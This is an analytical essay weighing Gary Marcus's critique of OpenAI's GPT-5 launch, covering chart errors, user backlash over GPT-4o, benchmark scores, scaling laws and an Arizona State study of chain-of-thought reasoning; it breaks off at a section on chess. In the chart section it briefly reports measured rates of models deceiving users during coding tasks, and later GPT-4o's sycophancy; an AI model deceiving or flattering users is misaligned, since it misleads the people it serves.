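# Gary Marcus's critique of OpenAI's GPT-5 launch in August 2025

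## What OpenAI promised and what Marcus claimed

GPT-5 is a family of large language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 7 August 2025. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Two days after the release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" (Marcus, 2025, *GPT-5*). He took it as confirmation of his long-standing argument that making language models bigger would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable and flexible as a human expert across most tasks.

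Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. Since May 2022 he has written a newsletter largely about the limits of LLMs. His most frequent opponent is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They disagree about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that training models on ever more data with ever more computing power will eventually produce AGI. Marcus calls relying on scale alone, without new architectures or symbolic components, "pure scaling."

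*The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) traces much of the enthusiasm for scaling to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They found that language models got better at predicting text along a power law as model size, the amount of data and training compute grew. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the prediction error by the same proportion, so progress is regular, but every further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The paper measured how well models predict text, and the idea that scaling would also lead to AGI is a hypothesis that goes beyond its findings.

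### The name, the product and the promises

People expected a great deal from any model called GPT-5 because the earlier whole-number versions had been large advances. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 "was a massive jump". Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, compares GPT-3 to a sedan and GPT-4 to a sports car. He credits those jumps to pre-training, the first and traditionally most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He says that when that progress faltered, the industry turned to post-training, which shapes how an existing model behaves and reasons. After releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI put out several models with lesser names (o1, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5) and held back the name GPT-5 for more than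 two years.

By August, some people did not expect GPT-5 to be a leap. *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models* (Albergotti, 2025) cites a report in The Information in which an unnamed source warned that the improvement would not match the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to Asianet Newsable, early testers told Reuters much the same, although GPT-5's abilities in coding, science and mathematics had impressed them.

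OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3, with smaller versions of each. Goldman reported that many users assumed they were getting a single new model trained from scratch. The difference affects how to interpret nearly all the evidence about GPT-5, because a silly answer in ChatGPT may have come from the fast model and a high test score from the reasoning model.

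Altman had been raising expectations since the start of the year. In a blog post on 5 January 2025, which VentureBeat (2025) covered the next day, he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The post gave no date, but around the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, as Time reported. The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, with no text. On the livestream, he said that GPT-3 had been like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4o perhaps like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

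Altman was more careful with reporters. At a briefing on 6 August he repeated the PhD line and called GPT-5 a "significant step" towards AGI, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025), but he also said it was not AGI. Windows Central quotes him more fully as saying that the model was "generally intelligent" but "still missing something quite important", including the ability to keep learning after its release. Marcus later wrote that Altman had implied GPT-5 could be tantamount to AGI. That fits poorly with the briefing, but it more fairly describes the impression that the January post, the Death Star image and the livestream left on people who never read about the briefing.

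### Marcus's position from 2022 to September 2025

The oldest part of Marcus's case is a 1998 experiment, which he describes to Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*. He trained small neural networks to output whatever number they received as input, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd numbers. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a final 1. A child would see the rule at once, but the networks had learned something that matched it only near the training examples. Researchers now use the term "distribution shift" for a gap between the examples a model trains on and those it later receives. Marcus holds that today's LLMs, despite their size, break down over such gaps for the same reason.

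He turned this into an argument about scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in the magazine Nautilus on 10 March 2022. He made two objections. The first was that scale improves word prediction, which is not genuine comprehension, so a model could keep improving by that measure without getting any closer to comprehension. The second was that the scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law, the long trend in computer chips. He thought the field was perhaps already near "a point of diminishing returns", and cited DeepMind's work on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

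Marcus's remedy was neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic. A rule of algebra applies to any number, including unfamiliar ones, but the networks he studied in 1998 could not generalize in this way. His working example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which combined a neural network with a classical search through possible moves.

Prominent people in the field mocked him for it. Altman publicly wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". By February 2025, six months before GPT-5 was released, Marcus was declaring that pure scaling had already failed. He accepted that giving models more computing time to reason while they answer would help for a while on some problems, mainly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the results.

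Then came the predictions. Marcus, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, listed seven of them. The post dates from late July 2025, since on 7 August he referred to it as "a couple weeks" old. In short:

1. GPT-5 would still be hard to control and would make stupid errors that nobody could fully foresee.
2. It would solve many items from older benchmarks, but its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would remain unreliable, particularly in longer and more complex scenarios.
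3. It would still hallucinate, that is, state falsehoods fluently, and its guardrails would be too weak in some cases and too strict in others.
4. Developers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software, such as databases, virtual assistants and agents.
5. By itself it would not be AGI. Without outside aids it could not beat Meta's program Cicero at the board game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or run a versatile household robot.
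6. Alignment, getting the system to follow human values such as truthfulness and harmlessness, would remain unsolved.
7. Scaling would help only up to a point, and trustworthy AGI would come from more structured systems with built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning.

At the end, Marcus revealed that he had copied nearly all of this from his own *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, posted on Christmas Day 2022. He had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and cut a few lines, including a forecast that the model would not be able to give reliable medical advice.

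It is a good joke with a serious point, because a list of weaknesses that still fits two and a half years later suggests that the weaknesses are fundamental. But the list fits partly because it is vague. Most of the items predict that some fault will "still" be there, with no rate given, so a model that hallucinated a tenth as often as GPT-4 could satisfy the third prediction as well as one that had not improved. A product launch could not settle the seventh, which is a forecast about the following decade and appeals to historians writing in 2043. The boldest sentence in the post is new and predicts improvement, with Marcus writing that GPT-5 would "surely be better, a lot better than GPT-4".

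Marcus's first reaction on launch day was fairly mild. In *GPT-5 hot take*, he credited OpenAI with "good progress on many fronts" and good pricing. He stood by his predictions and called the model "obviously not AGI" and not a giant leap. He complained that xAI's Grok 4 had beaten GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, and that OpenAI had left this comparison out of the livestream. He also noticed charts whose bars did not match their numbers.

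By 9 August the tone had changed. In his essay *GPT-5*, Marcus described the launch as a debacle. He wrote that users were in revolt and that the usual errors had turned up within hours: illegal chess moves, mislabelled drawings and a muddled physics demonstration. He called GPT-5 "just the latest incremental advance" and barely better than Grok 4. He considered a study from Arizona State University more important news. He said it fully vindicated his account of distribution shift and explained why one company after another had failed to make the leap. He concluded that nobody with intellectual integrity should still believe in pure scaling as a route to AGI.

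Marcus did concede in the essay that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model". In about an hour of use, he found that it answered several of his first questions correctly and failed completely only on images. He granted that it might be a moderate quantitative improvement, and a cheaper one. He also admitted that he had been badly wrong to predict that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable.

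Marcus (2025) made his case in the New York Times on 3 September, in *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*. He called GPT-5 "a step forward" that hallucinated less than its predecessors, but wrote that it "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". He also wrote that Grok 4 was only moderately better than Grok 2 after 100 times as much training, and that most people regarded Meta's very large Llama 4 as a failure. He asked governments and investors to fund research beyond scaling. Drawing on cognitive science, he suggested that AI systems should maintain explicit models of the world, start with core concepts such as space, time and causality, and use more than one mechanism of thought.

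### Five claims

Taken together, these texts make five claims about GPT-5 and what it means:

1. OpenAI botched the launch and oversold the model.
2. GPT-5 was only an incremental advance.
3. It failed in the same ways as its predecessors, because LLMs do not generalise beyond their training data.
4. It showed that scaling has diminishing returns.
5. Pure scaling will not reach AGI, and neurosymbolic AI is needed.

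Claim (2) depends on which model GPT-5 is compared with. Marcus's July forecast compared it with GPT-4, released in March 2023, while his August verdict relied on a comparison with Grok 4, which was a month old. Both statements would be right if GPT-5 were much better than GPT-4 but barely better than Grok 4, which is possible.

Marcus kept claims (4) and (5) separate in 2022, and they should be kept separate here. Claim (4) is about how much models improve with a given increase in data and compute. The power law of 2020 already implied that each further improvement would require more data and compute than the last, so the claim has force only if gains have fallen below that earlier trend. Claim (5) is about whether scaling can lead to AGI. Scaling could still reach AGI with diminishing returns, though slowly and at enormous expense. It could also fail to reach AGI even if returns on text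 prediction held up perfectly, which is what Marcus's first objection in the Nautilus essay amounts to. A disappointing GPT-5 is therefore evidence for (4) only if OpenAI trained it with far more compute than its predecessors, and even then it is weaker evidence for (5).

The second half of claim (5) needs separate support, since AGI might require something besides scale that has nothing to do with symbols. It is also unclear who was still defending pure scaling by August 2025. Goldman reported that when reporters asked Altman whether the scaling laws still held, he said they "absolutely" did, but he named smarter architectures and better data alongside computing power as the sources of future gains. Marcus said in the New York Times that OpenAI appeared to be "quietly" using some neurosymbolic methods already. If he is right, GPT-5 was not a clean test of pure scaling, and neither its blunders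 nor its successes can be attributed to scale alone.

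## Chart errors, user backlash and Altman's admission

Altman admitted within a day that the launch had gone badly, so Marcus's first claim needs little defending. It is less clear which of the week's embarrassments were related to the model's abilities. Marcus counted nearly all of them against the model, but several had other causes.

### The two charts

During the livestream, OpenAI showed a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs from software projects. GPT-5 scored 74.9% with reasoning and 52.8% without it. The older reasoning model o3 scored 69.1%, and GPT-4o scored 30.8%. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that o3's bar was the same height as GPT-4o's and shorter than the bar for GPT-5 without reasoning.

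A single mistake, drawing o3's bar at GPT-4o's height, would explain both oddities. Landymore reports in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* that the 52.8% bar was nearly twice as tall as o3's, which roughly fits, since 52.8 is 1.7 times GPT-4o's 30.8. The mistake made GPT-5's lead of less than six points over o3 look much larger. At the correct height, o3's bar would have been 92% as tall as GPT-5's, but if the other bars were to scale, it was drawn only about 41% as tall.

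The other faulty chart showed "coding deception", how often a model misled users during coding tasks, so a lower number was better. GPT-5 was labeled 50.0% and o3 47.4%, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* compared this chart with the corrected one on OpenAI's website, which gives GPT-5 16.5%. Since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5, the bars were right and GPT-5's label was wrong. The wrong label made GPT-5 look slightly more deceptive than o3, when in OpenAI's test it deceived users about a third as often.

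OpenAI also added a note to the coding chart saying the scores covered only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. PC Gamer reports that some observers suspected OpenAI of dropping awkward tasks to narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%. The figures are consistent with that suspicion but don't confirm it. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 tasks, so its score on all 500 would be between 71.5%, if it failed every missing task, and 76%, if it solved them all.

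Altman joked on X about "a mega chart screwup from us earlier". OpenAI apologised for an "unintentional chart crime", and Altman explained that "people were working late and were very tired", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. Tech.co took this to mean that AI was not at fault. Marcus wrote of "vibe-coded graphs", implying that someone had prompted an AI to make them and had not checked the result. He offered no evidence, and nobody has established whether GPT-5 made the charts. Tired staff could have drawn the bars themselves or failed to check a model's work. Since one error helped GPT-5 and the other hurt it, haste seems a better explanation than an attempt to mislead.

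### Mistakes that users posted

Screenshots of GPT-5's own mistakes began circulating within hours. Quartz collected several, including a map that labelled Oregon "Onegon" and Oklahoma "Gelahbrin", a timeline with a president called "Willian H. Brusen", and a wrong solution to 5.9 = x + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79). The newsletter writer Ed Zitron got a map of the United States with "West Wigina" and "Rhoder land". *GPT-5 failed the hype test* also reports that GPT-5 miscounted the state names that contain the letter R.

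The maps are weak evidence about the language model, because the garbled labels may have come from an older image generator that ChatGPT was still using. Marcus mentions this defence and rejects it because OpenAI had promised something "fully multimodal". That is a fair complaint about the advertising, but a model can spell Oregon correctly in text even when the picture comes out wrong. The algebra and letter-counting errors are better evidence because they occurred in text.

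One of the disputed examples came from OpenAI's own livestream, in which GPT-5 wrote a demonstration of the Bernoulli effect, the fall in a fluid's pressure where its flow speeds up. Marcus reports that a thread on the forum Hacker News "brutally dissected" the demonstration, but he does not say what was wrong with it. An error there would be stronger evidence than a user's screenshot, because companies usually rehearse their demonstrations and show the ones that work, though it would still be one example.

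A screenshot of one mistake is enough to refute Altman's sweeping boast of expertise "in anything", but it doesn't show how often the model makes that mistake. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). If each of them asked one question a week and GPT-5 blundered on one question in 10,000, there would be 70,000 blunders a week, and people would share the funniest. Marcus wrote that he would have been impressed by a system that went a week without users finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors", but with that many users, even a very reliable model would fail this test.

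Most of the screenshots also don't make clear which model answered. On 8 August Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher", his word for the router, had been down for a chunk of the previous day, "and the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". The developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the post, in which Altman also promised to adjust how the router chose between models and to make it clearer which one was answering. Only OpenAI could confirm the fault, and the explanation suited the company. But the router could give very uneven results even when it was working. Willison quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who complained that people asking "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, perhaps within a single conversation. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes split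 one query between models, which left subtle contradictions in the answer, though he could not confirm it.

### The removal of GPT-4o

The loudest complaints were about the loss of GPT-4o. OpenAI cut off access to it and GPT-5's other predecessors as soon as GPT-5 arrived in ChatGPT. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the result the largest user backlash in the company's history. Users found GPT-5 cold, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend, and one wrote on Reddit, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning". A petition to bring GPT-4o back had 3,000 signatures according to Marcus and more than 4,000 according to Newport, who was writing later, so both figures may be right.

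OpenAI quickly gave in to the backlash. In a Reddit Q&A on 8 August, Altman admitted that the launch "was a little more bumpy than we hoped for", as VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reported. He promised to let paid Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored the model by that evening.

Marcus wrote that 3,000 people "hated GPT-5 so much" that they petitioned for an older model. But people can miss GPT-4o even if GPT-5 is no less capable. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them, so some of the warmth that people missed was probably flattery that OpenAI had removed on purpose. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, quotes early measurements from OpenAI's system card showing that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones compared with the latest GPT-4o.

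Later user votes suggest that many people liked both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, ranks models using side-by-side comparisons, corrected for the length and formatting of answers. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists GPT-5's chat model first in that ranking on 20 September 2025. On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, GPT-4o was 11 points behind the leader in an October snapshot of the *Leaderboard Overview*. If the scores work like chess ratings, as they are meant to, GPT-4o would lose about 52 of every 100 votes against that leader.

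Some of the complaints did concern ability. Goldman reported that developers were unhappy with GPT-5's performance, and Falcon, the Lightning AI chief executive, told her he thought people were upset because the step from GPT-4 "was not noticeably better". But Willison called GPT-5 "my new favorite model", and Platformer judged it clearly superior to OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) suggested that excitement was muted because GPT-5 was best at turning an idea into a website or an app, which does not go viral as easily as pictures do. Marcus's account, in which only "a few influencers" dissented from the disappointment, leaves out a good deal of informed praise.

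### The Polymarket bet

Marcus cited Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. He wrote that on launch night, OpenAI's chance of having the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Quartz gives the same figures and calls them the market's "harsh verdict".

The verdict was quite narrow. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the rules of the bet, under which the winner would be the company with the highest score on LMArena's text leaderboard at noon on 31 August, with "style control" turned off. Style control corrects for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes for an answer that is no better in substance.

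GPT-5 led the leaderboard with the correction on, which was the version most visitors saw. With it off, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 1471 points to 1462, as a commenter pointed out in a Hacker News discussion of the article *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*. A nine-point gap means voters would prefer Gemini about 51 times in 100, but it was enough to decide the bet unless a model improved or a new one arrived before the end of the month.

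*Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader who noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5. He bet $4,500 on Gemini in a similar market and made $10,000 within a few hours.

Marcus's figures are right, but they show much less than he implied. Bettors had expected GPT-5 to win this popularity contest comfortably, and its narrow second place disappointed them. The odds fell so far because the bet paid out on who came first, however small the margin. The odds do not measure how good GPT-5 was, and changing one setting puts it first on the same votes.

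### Altman's admission and the "Waterloo" forecast

On 14 August Altman and other OpenAI executives had dinner with reporters in San Francisco. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he told them, according to The Verge's account, which OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco* excerpts. He added that traffic through the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, had doubled in 48 hours, and that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. Platformer, whose reporter also attended and relied partly on handwritten notes, reported him as saying that API revenue had doubled. Doubled traffic or revenue would be encouraging, since API developers choose a model by name and do not depend on ChatGPT's router. But some of them were surely just trying out a new release, and Altman is the only source for the numbers.

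Altman admitted to less than Marcus had charged. He conceded that OpenAI had been wrong to withdraw the old models so abruptly and had not considered how attached some people were to them. He thought "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot, which could still mean more than a million people. He did not concede that GPT-5 was a weak model. He said OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them.

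Marcus has the stronger case on the overselling. Altman had used the term AGI freely in January and again at the briefing before the launch, but in the week of the launch he told CNBC that it is "not a super useful term". That view is defensible, because people define AGI in so many ways. Still, Marcus presents the remark as a retreat in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, and it is hard to read it otherwise. He had already argued that people might have accepted another incremental update if Altman had not kept "hinting at the moon". Axios similarly concluded that the more AI companies promise, the greater the disappointment when a major release is more modest.

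Marcus went further in the Waterloo post, from later in August, writing that there was "a real sense" in which GPT-5 was starting to look like Altman's Waterloo. He hedged the comparison with a question mark in the title, and added that he would never count Altman fully out and that time would tell. In his 9 August essay, he had written that OpenAI's valuation would take a hit "in a rational world", but that it was "hard to know" whether the company could sustain one of $300 billion to $500 billion.

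OpenAI's sales have grown substantially since the GPT-5 launch. In August 2025 Quartz put its annual revenue at $13 billion and its valuation at $300 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, though it had barely changed in two months. This growth shows that the bad launch did no lasting damage to demand, but it does not vindicate GPT-5 itself, because OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

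Marcus's doubts about profits and competition have held up better. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). Marcus had also warned in August 2025 that Anthropic and Google were "nipping at their heels". Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, which exaggerates the gap, but OpenAI no longer has the commercial lead that GPT-5 was supposed to secure.

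## Tests of the model and of Marcus's explanation

Marcus wrote that GPT-5 was "barely better" than Grok 4 and "not that different from anything that came before". GPT-5's 2025 scores support the first claim. The second is roughly true compared with models released in the few months before the launch, but false compared with those from the two years before that.

### GPT-5's scores beside earlier models

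The GPT-5 scores in this table all come from the reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | Grok 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs fixed) | 54.6% | 69.1% | – | 74.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles solved) | – | 6.5% | about 16% | 9.9% |
| METR time horizon at 50% success | – | 1 h 32 min | 1 h 50 min | 2 h 17 min |
| FActScore (false claims, lower is better) | 6.7% | 23.5% | – | 2.8% |

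On SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test shown in the faulty launch chart, GPT-5 beat o3 by less than six points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 also made 45% fewer tool calls, but OpenAI had given it a prompt that stressed checking its solutions. The same prompt did not help o3. GPT-5's other gains over o3 were very uneven. In simulated customer service for a telecom company, GPT-5 completed 96.7% of tasks and o3 completed 58.2%, but in the airline version of the same test, GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3.

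ARC-AGI-2 is a test of abstract reasoning from the organization ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts at applying the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can practise for it. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle.

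GPT-5 clearly lost to Grok 4 on this test, as Marcus said. But Grok 4 cost $2 to $4 per puzzle, much more than GPT-5, according to ARC Prize figures reported by The Decoder. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Grok 4 scored about 68%, and GPT-5 scored 65.7% at half the cost. The two were also close on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports 42% for GPT-5 Pro, the version that reasons longest, and about 44% for Grok 4 Heavy.

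Grok 4's score on ARC-AGI-2 shows that OpenAI had lost its lead, which was one of Marcus's points, but it also counts against the idea that LLMs in general had stalled. Grok 4 is an LLM too, and a month before GPT-5 came out it nearly doubled the best score in an earlier table from ARC Prize, which was 8.6%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how hard a task a model can finish. It times human experts on a set of tasks, then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. GPT-5's horizon was 49% longer than o3's and 25% longer than Grok 4's, the previous record. Horizons for an 80% success rate are much shorter,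 at 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for o3.

On this measure, GPT-5's 49% gain over o3 was in line with an already fast trend. METR had estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 onwards. When GPT-5 was released, o3 was less than four months old, so at that pace GPT-5 should have improved on it by about 44%.

Comparing GPT-5 with o3 exaggerates the progress on hallucinations, because o3 was unusually prone to making things up. OpenAI announced that GPT-5's reasoning model was about 80% less likely than o3 to make a factual error in answers to typical ChatGPT questions. OpenAI also had an AI grader look up the claims in each model's answers to FActScore, a set of open-ended factual questions. o3 got 23.5% of its claims wrong, while GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that does no long reasoning, got 6.7% wrong. On two similar sets of questions,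 called LongFact, GPT-4.1 made slightly fewer false claims than GPT-5. Part of the improvement over o3 therefore only fixed a problem that had got worse with o3. With web search on, GPT-5 made about 45% fewer errors than GPT-4o. Marcus was right that hallucinations "linger", though at a considerably lower rate.

### Whether GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a big jump

Altman said the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had been "showing our hand", meaning that the models it released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made GPT-5 much less surprising. Marcus disagreed, arguing that people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances when they arrived but did not see GPT-5 as one.

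The two jumps are hard to compare directly because most tests that can tell GPT-5 from o3 would be far too hard for GPT-3, but METR's trend allows a rough estimate. GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. If all three models were on the trend line at release, the time horizon grew about 26-fold in the first interval and about 18-fold in the second. By this estimate, Altman's claim is somewhat exaggerated in proportional terms, although the second jump was much larger in minutes. "Not that different" is much less accurate than Altman's claim.

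The other scores are consistent with this. GPT-5 fixed more than twice as many of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified as GPT-4o, which is itself newer than the GPT-4 of 2023. Marcus's July forecast of a large improvement over GPT-4 was therefore correct. The comparison with Grok 4 in his August verdict measures OpenAI's lead over its rivals on a particular day. A month-old rival is a poor baseline for judging whether LLMs were still improving, because any two good models released a month apart will look much alike.

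Many users still had a fair reason to share his impression, because of the unevenness Mollick had complained about. Without reasoning, GPT-5 scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly less than GPT-4.1. Chollet and colleagues cite Altman's figure that only about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had ever used a "thinking" mode. For most of the others, the new model was the fast one, and their point of comparison was GPT-4o.

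### The Arizona State study

Marcus's third claim is about why LLMs fail, and scores alone can't settle it. His main new evidence was an Arizona State University study, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025). He said it vindicated him, writing that the team had found his 1998 result to be true "even in the latest, greatest models".

That last part is wrong. In the August 2025 version, the team trained very small models from scratch and ran no experiments on GPT-5, Grok 4 or any other commercial system. The standard model followed the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but had only 4 layers and an internal width of 32 numbers. Google's Gemini appears once, in an anecdote in the introduction, where it calls 1776 a leap year and then concludes that it was a normal year.

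The models learned puzzles made of two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so NCCYR becomes CCYRN. (The paper's formal definition moves the last letter to the front, but its worked examples move the first letter to the end.) A model received a string and the labels of two operations. It had to write the result of the first operation, which served as its chain of thought, and then the answer. The experiments used four-letter strings, of which there are 456,976.

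Zhao and colleagues then varied how far the test was from the training. For a test in which the model had to apply the 13-letter shift twice, they counted how often it got the whole chain exactly right:

- 100% when it had trained on that same combination
- 0.01% when it had trained on the three other combinations of the two operations
- 0% when it had trained only on moving the first letter

The 0% is unsurprising, because neither a model nor a person could know what the label for the 13-letter shift means without having seen it before. The 0.01% is the striking result, because anyone who knew both operations could carry them out in any order.

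In one of the paper's examples, the model was given AAAD and told to shift it twice. It correctly wrote NNNQ after the first shift. A second shift would have brought back AAAD, but the model moved the first letter to the end instead and answered NNQN. In its training, every example that began with a shift had continued with a move. The model got the first step right every time in this test but almost never reached the right answer. Its few successes were probably accidents, because some strings, such as ANAN, turn into NANA under either operation. There are 26 such strings, or 0.006% of all strings, which rounds to the 0.01% success rate that the team reported.

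This reproduces the pattern of Marcus's 1998 experiment with even and odd numbers. The models had the same trouble with length. After training only on four-letter strings, they got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right.

The failures were also very easy to repair. When the team trained the model further on about 0.015% of the new kind of problem, it quickly learned to solve the rest. That is about 70 examples if the percentage refers to the full set. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen, and warn against mistaking it for true generalization. But a model that learns from 70 examples to handle hundreds of thousands of strings is generalizing in some sense. The result also makes it risky to draw conclusions about commercial models from this one, because they have trained on a vast range of text and may seldom lack relevant examples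 so completely.

The mathematics in the paper adds less than it seems to. Its first theorem says, in simplified form:

test error ≤ training error + Λ × Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data

Here Δ is the distance between the training examples and the test examples, and Λ is a constant. The formula gives an upper limit on the error. The error can grow with distance but need not, so the formula cannot show that chain-of-thought reasoning must break down far from the training data. A second theorem predicts an exponential collapse, but its proof assumes that every new letter, operation or ordering multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

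### Goedecke's objections and the 2026 revision

The software engineer Sean Goedecke raised three objections in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* First, he argued that shifting letters is computation, not reasoning. He said a real reasoning model works in human language and chooses between approaches, writing words like "wait" when it detects a possible mistake, whereas the letter puzzles leave no room to change approach. Second, he estimated that the model had about 600,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and doubted that the results would carry over to models with 1, 10 or 100 billion. Third, he objected that the paper never compares its models with people, who also rely on familiar templates and do badly outside their own field.

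The objection about size is the most damaging to Marcus, because he had presented the study as a finding about the best models of the day. The objection about language also has some force. Chollet and colleagues quote Claude Opus 4.5 stopping in the middle of a puzzle to "re-examine" its answer, which could catch a wrong second step. The comparison with people is weaker. It counts against the paper's general remarks about heuristics, but a person who knew both operations would have done much better than the model in the central experiment.

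The 2025 version already reported much the same results for models of different sizes, but all of them were trained from scratch on the letter puzzles. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title in July 2026, in *Findings of ACL 2026*, a companion volume to a leading conference on computational linguistics. The revision still concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training data. Its models are still trained from scratch in an artificial environment, which does little to answer the objection about language, and its abstract mentions no comparison with people. Marcus was describing the August 2025 version, so the revision cannot make his description accurate.

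Marcus would have had better support from people who test the leading models. Chollet and colleagues argue that current systems' reasoning is tied to what they know in a way that human reasoning is not. They say AI can reliably take over a task when the training text covers the subject well and the answers can be checked. This is close to Marcus's view of distribution shift, and it explains why models did so well in mathematics and programming. But they also credit reasoning models with real progress and some ability to deal with new problems, which Marcus hardly acknowledges in his essay. They designed ARC-AGI-2 to measure that ability, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 was solving 95.8% of it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It is debatable how much of that score reflects adaptation to new rules, since Chollet and colleagues had already warned that models were picking up knowledge of the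 puzzle format that inflates their scores.

### Chess

Marcus also often cites chess, which is a good test of his theory. The rules are short and exact, and models have been trained on many games, so unfamiliarity with chess can't explain illegal moves. But most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before. To make a legal move there, a model has to apply the rules, because it has no earlier game to copy from.

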